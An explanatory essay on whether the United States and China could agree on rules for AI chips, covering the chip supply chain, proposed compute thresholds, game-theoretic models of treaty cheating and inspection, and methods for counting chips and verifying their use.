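# Can the United States and China agree on rules for AI computing hardware?

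## What a hardware agreement would cover and who would have to join

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware that trains and runs it. "Compute" means processing power and the chips that supply it. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of connected AI chips over weeks or months. These chips are data-centre processors built for AI, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. Most developers working at that scale are in the United States or China, so a rule on chips that left out either country would miss much of what it was meant to govern. An agreement between the two would have to work even though their governments do not trust each other's assurances.

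Whether they could agree on such a rule depends on whether anyone can check compliance, whether each government would let the other check, and whether either wants the rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as the processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is keeping to the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Verification in this sense, such as a camera in a data centre, does not force anyone to comply, whereas a chip that shuts itself off is a form of enforcement.

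*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets out the usual case for regulating chips, which is that governments can detect, withhold and count them. Large training runs are detectable because they need physical sites that draw a lot of power. Export controls and licences can keep advanced chips from a buyer. The amount of arithmetic a chip performs can be measured, and it indirectly indicates how capable the resulting model will be. A trained model is harder to control because it is a file that anyone with access can copy.

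Few advocates of chip rules think compute is the ideal thing to limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, write that people testing finished models cannot look for dangers they have not thought of. They would instead use tests to adjust the compute limit. Regulators would lower it when a model matches an earlier one's performance with less compute.

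### The supply chain

Governments can withhold AI chips because so few companies can make them. The American company Nvidia designs the large majority. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced processors that go into AI chips. It makes most of them with a generation of its technology that Scher and colleagues estimate only two or three plants support. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins the processor to its memory, and according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), there is no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. The memory, called high-bandwidth memory, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

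Lithography, most fabrication and packaging, and two of the three memory makers are outside the United States and China. An agreement between the two on future chips would therefore still need the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to help count them. Including Taiwan would be difficult because Beijing claims the island as its territory and would resist any text that treated it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

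China also has a growing chip industry. Foreign suppliers' records cannot account for the chips Chinese plants make, so an accurate count will depend more on Beijing's consent as that industry grows.

The narrow supply chain helps much more with new chips than with those already sold. Halting all new production would not reveal hidden capacity, meaning chips that no declaration or registry covers. Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Improvements in distributed training, where separate sites work on one model, will also let many small data centres act as a single large one.

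### Export controls, supplier regimes and agreements between rivals

Governments already restrict AI chips, mostly without consulting the country they are restricting. An export control is a state's rule about what its companies may sell abroad. The American export controls on AI chips, in force since October 2022, target China, which has no say in them. Ansari notes that these controls depend on several things they do not provide, including a way to detect diversion (the transfer of a legally exported chip to a buyer or country barred from having it) and a way to stop remote access (a customer renting computing power on chips located in another country).

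A supplier regime is an arrangement among producing states to restrict what they sell to others. During the Cold War, Western governments used a committee called CoCom to coordinate their controls on sales to the Communist bloc, including sales of semiconductors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does similar work for nuclear technology. Members of such a regime have to trust one another, or at least share an interest, but they don't need the cooperation of the countries they refuse to supply.

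In an agreement between rivals, each side accepts limits on itself and has to show the other that it is keeping them. The US-Soviet missile treaties worked this way. Under a similar agreement on AI chips, American and Chinese officials would learn where the other country's data centres are.

Scher and colleagues combine two of these arrangements, a US-Chinese agreement and a supplier regime aimed at everyone who stays out. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments whose participation matters. They also concede that international cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls and very strong protection against theft preserve the American lead, at least in the short term. American officials who believe this have little reason to negotiate.

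### What the parties could promise

The promises that rivals might make about hardware run from nearly costless to very intrusive.

The mildest form of agreement is an incident notice, in which one government tells the other that something has gone wrong, such as an AI system causing damage across a border. This requires only two governments and a secure line between them. The sender chooses what to disclose, and neither side has to count chips.

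A chip inventory is more demanding because each government must declare how many AI chips it has, of what type and where, and update the list as chips arrive or wear out. START I, the 1991 US-Soviet arms control treaty, set a precedent by having the two sides exchange the locations of their declared strategic weapons. An inventory's accuracy depends on each government's honesty unless someone can compare it with sales records, many of which are held by companies in third countries.

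Location checks test whether a declared chip is where its owner says it is. Inspectors can visit, count chips and leave cameras behind, which needs no new technology but does require access to the site. The remote alternative is attestation, a cryptographically signed report by a device about its identity, software or activity. A chip could answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies would show roughly where it was. The weakness of this method is that anyone who extracts the chip's secret signing key can fake its location.

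Verifying limits on training requires checking what chips do, rather than where they are. One method is compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, and a verifier checks the entries, partly by re-running some of the declared jobs. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The verifier has to see some of the work itself, which both governments would consider secret. Scher and Thiergart call for re-running jobs in a facility that both sides trust not to leak, but say this would be hard to achieve.

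Remotely enforced limits go furthest. They rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in or attached to a chip that report on or limit its use. A chip might stop after a set amount of computation, or run only while it holds a valid licence that a foreign government could decline to renew. A state that accepted this would let its rival shut off chips that part of its economy, and perhaps its armed forces, depend on.

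Published proposals are less likely to include the most intrusive measures. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and four include kill switches. Researchers wrote all eight, so the counts reflect what specialists think is worth proposing and are little evidence of what either government would sign.

### Where to draw the line

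Any limit on training needs a unit of measurement. The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, that it uses. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a developer has extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Ansari points out that this and similar rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

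FLOP can be converted into a number of chips using the H100's peak speed, which is 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Training runs achieve only part of that peak. At about 40%, one H100 does roughly 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, and 10,000 of them do about 10²⁵ in 30 days. H100-equivalents measure a quantity of AI chips by the number of H100s that would give the same performance, so Nvidia's and Huawei's chips can be counted together.

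Four published proposals give thresholds, which differ widely. They are the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised), and *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues. The figures below follow Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, and the last column applies the conversion above.

| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | H100s that reach the ban in 30 days |
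|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP, or 16 H100s | about 1,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | about 10,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10¹⁹ FLOP a second | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP a second | about 1 million |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP a second | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP a second | about 1 million |

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, so their entry is less firm than it appears. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, later listed the same figure as a strict limit.

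The table includes both limits on total operations and limits on hardware capacity, which *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) treats separately. To check a hardware cap, an inspector needs to know how many chips an actor has and how they are connected. Checking a cap on operations also requires knowing how the chips have been used. The hardware cap can also be the stricter of the two. If Miotti's limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP a second refers to peak 16-bit speed, it allows a cluster of about 10,000 H100s, which would need about eight years to reach the 10²⁷ ban. Aguirre's limit, ten times higher, would allow the same run in under ten months.

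Scher and colleagues set their ban below the amount of training compute developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train. They want a margin because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, historically by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could in two years produce a model as capable as one that now takes nine times as much compute. A fixed threshold would therefore allow more capable models over time, but if regulators kept lowering it, the rules would cover smaller clusters and more owners.

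The drafters' limit of 16 H100s is a similar compromise. That many chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own them. Under the drafters' assumptions, which include faster 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the slower rate in the conversion above, they would need about 18 days and five years. A lower limit would be safer in theory, but the drafters already expect clusters of under 100 chips to be difficult to find.

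### What a complete draft asks

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a full treaty. The institute is an American group that regards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in every field, as a likely cause of human extinction. The draft is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and few governments would take that goal as a starting point. But it spells out obligations that shorter proposals leave vague.

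The United States and China would be the founding members of an executive council, each with a veto over the technical body that runs the system. Within 120 days, every party would move all clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and submit a register of them, with serial numbers where available. Each party would update its register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. The body's monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any plant they could not monitor would stop making chips.

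A developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would submit its training code and data, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom could refuse. An American company would therefore need a Chinese inspector's approval even for a run that 16 chips could finish in weeks. Inspectors would monitor chip use continuously, and if they could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off. Military and intelligence sites could have fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks, though the drafters admit that unequal treatment might look unfair.

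The obligations also go well beyond hardware. The draft restricts research that makes training more efficient, because better algorithms would undo a limit on chips. It also restricts research into better AI chips, and it provides for interviews with scientists to check that they have stopped doing restricted work.

The provision for suspected cheating is weak because the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. A party could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, with access due within 24 hours of the council's call, but the council would have to approve the inspection by consensus. If one country blocked it, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and, as a last resort, on an article that permits sabotage or military strikes against AI hardware and commits the parties not to treat measured action of that kind as aggression. Relying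 on that commitment would be very risky between two nuclear powers.

Leaving the agreement would also be hard. A party would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, surrender or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The drafters mention but do not adopt a stronger guarantee, which would let each country permanently shut off the other's chips.

They do not expect agreement soon. They wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop, and that the United States would lose its lead under the plan. The treaty would also need members beyond the United States and China. They estimate that a halt by those two countries without global enforcement would last only until the next country caught up, likely in a couple of years. An agreement limited to incident notices or inventories would need far fewer members, and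 their hypothetical route to the full treaty starts with similarly modest steps, such as joint declarations and limited disclosures about chips. Secure channels, confidential lists of data-centre locations and advance notice of large training runs come next. The two governments negotiate a ban and test ways to verify it only after those steps.

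## What theory says about rivals' incentives to accept limits

The full treaty's drafters did not expect either government to sign it soon. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why. It can show which beliefs would make a limit on chips worth keeping and how good the checks would have to be, but it can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

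### The race as a repeated game

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit AI training, and each chooses every year whether to comply or secretly cheat. If both comply, each receives a payoff of R that year. If only one cheats, it receives T that year. If the deal collapses, both race openly and each receives P a year from then on. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P, so both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each would gain most in a given year by cheating while the other complies.

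The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives next year's payoff compared with this year's. The chance that cheating is detected by the end of the year is d, and detection ends the deal for good.

A government that always complies receives R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−δ). If it cheats for one year, it receives T at once. After that it faces a permanent race with probability d, and otherwise the deal continues. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

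R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δ[dP/(1−δ) + (1−d)R/(1−δ)].

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and rearranging gives

d ≥ (1−δ)(T−R) / (δ(R−P)).

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises with the gain from cheating (T−R) and falls with the loss from a collapsed deal (R−P). The condition is the same for a government that plans to cheat every year.

Suppose R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.8. If T is 5, the deal holds as long as a year's cheating has at least a 0.25 chance of being detected. If T is 10, the chance must be at least 0.875. If T is 12, it would have to be 1.125, so even certain detection at the end of the year would not deter cheating. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for either government.

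Impatience also raises the chance of detection needed to sustain cooperation. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.5, detection must be certain even if the payoff from cheating while the other side complies (T) is only 5. A government might be this impatient if it expected the race to be over within a few years.

More frequent checks help if the gains from cheating build up gradually. If the payoffs are yearly rates and the two sides check each other every three months, the quarterly discount factor is about 0.95, and a T of 12 requires only about a 0.26 chance of detection each quarter. Frequent checks help much less if one secret training run could decide the race.

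Belief that an AI lead would be decisive raises T. The lead that worries strategists most is in artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most economically or militarily important tasks. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that this lead would be decisive. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI would not make a disarming first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power reliable, nor provide a perfect defence against nuclear attack. Even a country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, T is lower than many people in the AI industry suppose. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that governments act on what they believe a technology can do.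 A mistaken belief in a decisive lead would therefore undermine a deal as much as a correct one.

### Fear of being cheated

The condition above leaves out the payoff to a government that complies while its rival cheats. That payoff doesn't affect a government's own temptation to cheat, but it matters a great deal in deciding whether to join. Neither side can see the other's T. A 0.25 chance of being caught by inspectors would deter a rival whose T is 5 but not one whose T is 10. A government that can't tell which rival it faces may stay out, even if it would have complied.

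*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, models two identical countries that choose at the same time between a careful approach to AGI and an accelerated one. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the careful one has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe.

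The outcome depends on whether the expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5−x)(A−B), is larger than c. The table gives one country's payoffs for the illustrative values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, which make that gain 2.

| Shared cost | This country's choice | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | Careful | 6 | 3 |
| c = 1 | Accelerate | 7 | 5 |
| c = 3 | Careful | 6 | 1 |
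| c = 3 | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate and get 5, although they would each get 6 if both were careful. When c is 3, each country does best by doing what its rival does, which makes this a coordination game. With these payoffs, a country should be careful only if it thinks the chance of its rival accelerating is below one in three. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint could therefore still end up racing.

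Abraham and her colleagues also model a version in which the countries choose again each round until one of them develops AGI. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, provided careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. It becomes harder as AGI's expected arrival gets closer. The threat works only if each country can tell what the other is doing.

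In the model, both countries have the same payoffs, information and view of the risks. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be realistic, since the United States may care more about building the most advanced AI models and China more about getting them widely used.

### Monitoring can reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why states fail to limit their weapons, because a state can always prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access. By this argument, if poor detection is the obstacle to an agreement between the United States and China, the two governments could allow more inspections. With good enough monitoring, neither side would need to trust the other.

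In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may build up its arms, and the other can respond with war, sanctions or a build-up of its own. The first state chooses whether to admit monitors. If monitoring had no side effects, the two would always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was. Coe and Vaynman assume short periods, so perfect monitoring catches cheating as it begins and the other side can respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. The result differs from the case above in which T was 12 because the cheat there had a year's head start.

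But monitoring can also make the inspected state less secure. An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack it. So monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

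Suppose that in the repeated game, satellites and spies alone give a 0.3 chance of detecting cheating each year. That is enough if T is 5, so neither side needs to admit inspectors. If T is 10, inspections would have to raise the chance to 0.875. A government that thought it unsafe to allow inspections that raised the chance above 0.6 would refuse, even if it did not intend to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three very different settings. They argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after 1991 because it expected the United States to use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, so the inspections it was resisting would have helped to clear it. Between the world wars, Britain opposed the inspections needed for a general limit on arms because they would have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did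 limit their largest warships, which intelligence services could count without entering shipyards. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure shows the cases are important, but not how much of the spending a better solution to the inspection problem would have prevented. Coe and Vaynman rely on what officials said and wrote at the time, and a government that dislikes a limit for other reasons may give inspections as its objection.

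The conflict between transparency and security is more severe in some cases than in others. Inspectors need more access when the restricted item is small, quick to produce, spread over many sites or similar to something permitted. They do more damage to security when the same sites hold other secrets, or when the government is normally secretive. Coe and Vaynman did not apply these tests to AI chips.

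### Telling military use from civilian use

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why the conflict between monitoring a deal and protecting secrets is worse for some technologies than for others. Nearly all technology has both military and civilian uses, so they look at two features that vary. One is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how much monitoring a deal needs. The other is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much else the monitors would see.

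They tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies and found that agreements mostly followed the expected pattern.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few technical obstacles to a deal | Warships: deals that rely on each side's own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: deals with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no deals |

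Modern space technology is also in the bottom-right corner, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Many civilian satellites could be used to attack other satellites, so a ban on anti-satellite weapons would have required close inspection. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that such inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian activity in space.

A technology can move between these categories. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and similar launch pads. The United States wanted to inspect both kinds of site, but the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles were in hardened silos and space rockets had grown larger. American intelligence could tell them apart from a distance, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

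Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian AI systems can look identical from outside and because armed forces and companies are adopting AI for a very wide range of tasks. In their chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that verifying limits on large AI models would probably require disclosing algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. They think an AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would fail for this reason even if political relations were good.

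Their argument is about models, and they don't assess a plain count of chips, which would reveal much less. The 2023 study also leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it didn't test chips. Vaynman and Volpe say most of the technologies they left out would probably belong in the dead zone. But they add that states had little to gain from limiting those technologies, which makes the lack of agreements weak evidence about chips.

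Measurements taken from chips might help distinguish AI from other heavy computing. Ansari describes a RAND game-theoretic analysis of compute thresholds that identifies a possible signal, the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. This signal would not show whether the AI was for a bank or an army. The same analysis treats checks on customers' identities as independent of any compute threshold, because they depend on knowing who is using the chips and why.

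Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military uses of AI distinguishable from civilian ones rather than limiting AI itself. Under their proposal, a "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree to mark military AI systems, for example by running them on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from large markets. Rivals could share such a hardware rule, but it would not limit how much compute anyone used.

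### What rivals learn about each other

A government that monitors its rival learns whether the rival is cheating, and also which of them is ahead and by how much. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines how that knowledge affects a race for a powerful and dangerous military technology. States in the model can move faster by giving up some safety, and an accident would harm all of them. The paper compares cases in which states know no one's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's.

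In one model of races between states, a race is usually more dangerous when it is more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance brings a larger increase in the chance of winning. Information about rivals can raise or lower the danger, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while states that discover they are nearly level have reason to take more risks. A chip inventory could therefore calm the race or intensify it, depending on what the two governments learned from it. The model does not include a treaty, so it leaves out the inventory's value for catching cheats, which would have to be weighed together with any calming effect.

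### The leader's fear and the laggard's fear

In most of these models, the rivals are equals. In practice, one side will usually think it is ahead when negotiations start. The leader then worries that it will lose its lead under a limit, while the laggard worries that the limit will make the gap permanent.

Both fears make compliance harder to secure. With the earlier numbers and a T of 5, equal rivals needed a detection chance of 0.25. A leader that expects to do well in an open race might put P at 2 instead of 1, which raises the required chance to 0.5. If it expects to do as well by racing as by restraint, no amount of monitoring will persuade it to comply. A laggard that resents a frozen gap might put R at 2 instead of 3, which would require a detection chance of 0.75.

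Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply similar reasoning to a deal based on chips. They propose attaching to each AI chip a secure processor that could report on the chip's work or restrict it. In their model, keeping the deal is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth W, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0. If a race has a probability D of ending in catastrophe and the first side to cheat would otherwise win with probability q, the expected value of cheating is W(1−D)q. The deal is stable when this is less than 1.

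Aarne and Petrie suggest values of 1.5 for W and 0.1 for D. The deal then holds as long as the first side to cheat has a chance of winning below 0.74, and they think quick detection could keep it well under that. But the threshold is sensitive to W, and falls to 0.56 if a government thinks winning is worth twice as much as the deal. Their model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. They concede that most states would prefer defeat to catastrophe, which makes cheating more tempting than the model implies.

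They apply the same condition to a leader, and say that a country with an 80% chance of winning might still join on plausible assumptions. With the values they suggest, it would not, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it, more than the deal. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the laggard offered concessions that made the deal slightly more valuable.

In other models, the leader makes the concessions. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. This resembles the nuclear bargain, in which states without the bomb get help with civilian technology. Each side keeps the pact because it would lose by leaving. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither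 too large nor too small. A compute agreement might therefore be possible for only a limited time, and neither side could be sure when that would be.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that, even without a deal, a laggard waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, provided that the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable. A capable laggard in a bitter rivalry may risk using the technology before anyone knows how to make it safe. A treaty that keeps such a country in second place would do little to change its mind. Vaynman and Volpe remarked in 2023 that China seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it had caught up with the United States.

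### Shared danger

Supporters of an agreement reply that both sides would lose an unrestrained race. Suppose that whenever either country breaks the limit, the danger of catastrophe lowers both countries' payoffs by 2 points a year. In the case where T was 10, T falls to 8 and P falls from 1 to −1, so the required chance of detection drops from 0.875 to about 0.31. In the previously hopeless case, where T was 12, the required chance is now about 0.44.

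This works only if restraint removes the danger. If other countries or private groups built the dangerous systems anyway, a catastrophe could be just as likely under the deal. R would then fall by 2 as well, and the required chance of detection would not change. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls once someone has demonstrated it, so that more and more actors want to acquire it. A deal between two governments would then protect them less each year unless they could stop the others.

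Both governments would also have to believe that the danger is real and that racing causes it, and each would have to know that the other believed this. Aarne and Petrie base their 10% risk figure partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. Researchers' estimates are poor evidence of what governments believe. In the coordination game, a government that fears catastrophe may still race if it expects its rival to.

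### Confidential verification

The technical reply to Coe and Vaynman is that governments could have strong monitoring without losing security if a device could confirm that a data centre had kept the rules without revealing anything else about its work. Aarne and Petrie's processor is one such device.

The inspected country would have to trust the device not to leak its secrets, and the inspecting country would have to trust it not to give false reports. Aarne and Petrie expect rivals to suspect hidden weaknesses in each other's designs. They suggest designing the device jointly, or passing everything through two processors, one made by each side. Ansari's survey of the engineering finds that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are the least developed.

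If the device only reports violations, each side keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips, and a very fast race could follow if the deal broke down. If the device blocks forbidden work, a country that found a way around it could pull ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie think this second risk could make states less willing to accept limits that the device enforces than limits it only verifies.

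Even a perfect device would protect only the secrets inside the chips. Inspectors would still learn where the data centres were, and Coe and Vaynman argue that an inspected state has reason to fear revealing information about targets. The device would also provide no information about chips that a government had never declared.

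## What engineers think can be counted and checked

Because undeclared chips would escape any such device, an agreement would have to start with an inventory. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: finding existing AI chips, tracking new ones as factories make them, and stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work. Published proposals focus on monitored chips, but the two researchers expect the search for hidden ones to fail first.

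### Counting chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tried to work out from public sources who owns the world's AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to other owners, including smaller and unknown companies. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say whether these totals are adjusted for performance, so a million missing chips might have more or less computing power than a million H100s.

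Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch's survey, which covers only large data centres, has used building permits, company documents and satellite images to locate about three million chips, or 15% of the total. Governments could also demand private sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips were equivalent to H100s, together they could do about 10²⁷ FLOP in 30 days, which is the highest threshold for a ban in the four proposals compared earlier. They would also draw about a gigawatt of power, so hiding them all in one place would be extremely difficult.

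Inspectors could check a register of chips without visiting every chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing, a random check of n chips will find at least one missing with probability of about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Suppose a country with a million registered chips has secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 1%. A check of 300 chips would reveal this about 95% of the time. If the country had moved only 1,000, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips for the same result. Sampling can't find chips that were never registered.

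New chips are easier to track. Koopmanschap and Barten think no secret factory could make advanced AI chips today, because the plants are too large and complex. If the parties tracked all new production, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But the two researchers don't examine how officials in either country would check that the other country was tracking its own factories honestly.

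Baker and colleagues think an inventory of chips is still possible despite the risk of revealing targets, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk with their nuclear bases. They consider a list of chips less sensitive than a record of what the chips did, because that record would contain the models and methods that companies most want to protect.

### Searching for hidden data centres

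Satellites can find large data centres because AI chips produce a lot of heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet the computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a building this small with so much cooling equipment looks unusual from above. Smaller sites look more ordinary. The descriptions in the table follow Koopmanschap and Barten, and the last two columns use the earlier conversion of about 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second for each H100.

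| H100s | Power | What an observer could see | FLOP in 30 days | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 10²⁵ | 1.3×10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 10²⁴ | 1.3×10²⁵ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10²³ | 1.3×10²⁴ |

In a month, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could do about three times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. A container of 100 H100s would take less than ten months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

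The 10 MW limit comes from a single public analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the owners of these data centres had not tried to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined state could conceal a site of 10,000 H100s, and they can't entirely rule out a hidden site of 100,000.

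Electricity records would help, but they have similar limits. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and probably missed some in China. Factories, universities and cryptocurrency miners also draw that much power, so inspectors would have to investigate each candidate further. A site using 0.1 MW would be hard to pick out because millions of ordinary businesses use as much. Foreign inspectors would also need the host country's help to see its electricity records, which they don't need for satellite images.

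### What the verifier has to establish

Checking what known chips do is a separate problem. Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, looked for ways to monitor the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. They drew on published research and 18 interviews with experts, and released the result as a working paper before formal peer review. They call the government that checks the "verifier". The operator of a data centre would declare its work, and the verifier would have to establish that

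- the declared jobs really took place as described,
- those jobs obeyed the rules,
- known data centres did no other large jobs, and
- no large data centres remained hidden.

A government that wanted to cheat would do so where these checks are weakest. Suppose the verifier has a 0.9 chance of detecting forbidden work in a declared data centre but only a 0.3 chance of finding a hidden one. The government would use a hidden one, so the stronger check on declared centres would not deter it.

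Baker and his colleagues propose six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer independently had a 30% chance of revealing a violation, the six together would have an 88% chance. The real layers would be less independent, since a secret project confined to a few loyal people, for example, would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence together.

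### Evidence from the chips themselves

Security features inside a chip could provide the most direct evidence of what the chip has done. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. That software could record each job and sign the record with a secret key, certifying that a particular model came from particular code and data. Another feature, Confidential Computing, runs an agreed program on encrypted data without revealing either side's secrets to the other. A verifier could use it to test a rival's model and learn only whether the model passed.

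Baker and colleagues report that Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced early versions of Confidential Computing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used the technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined. Everyone in that pilot wanted it to work, so it is weak evidence of how the technology would hold up against a hostile government. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that the versions for AI chips available in early 2025 couldn't cover a job that ran on several chips at once. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would be able to.

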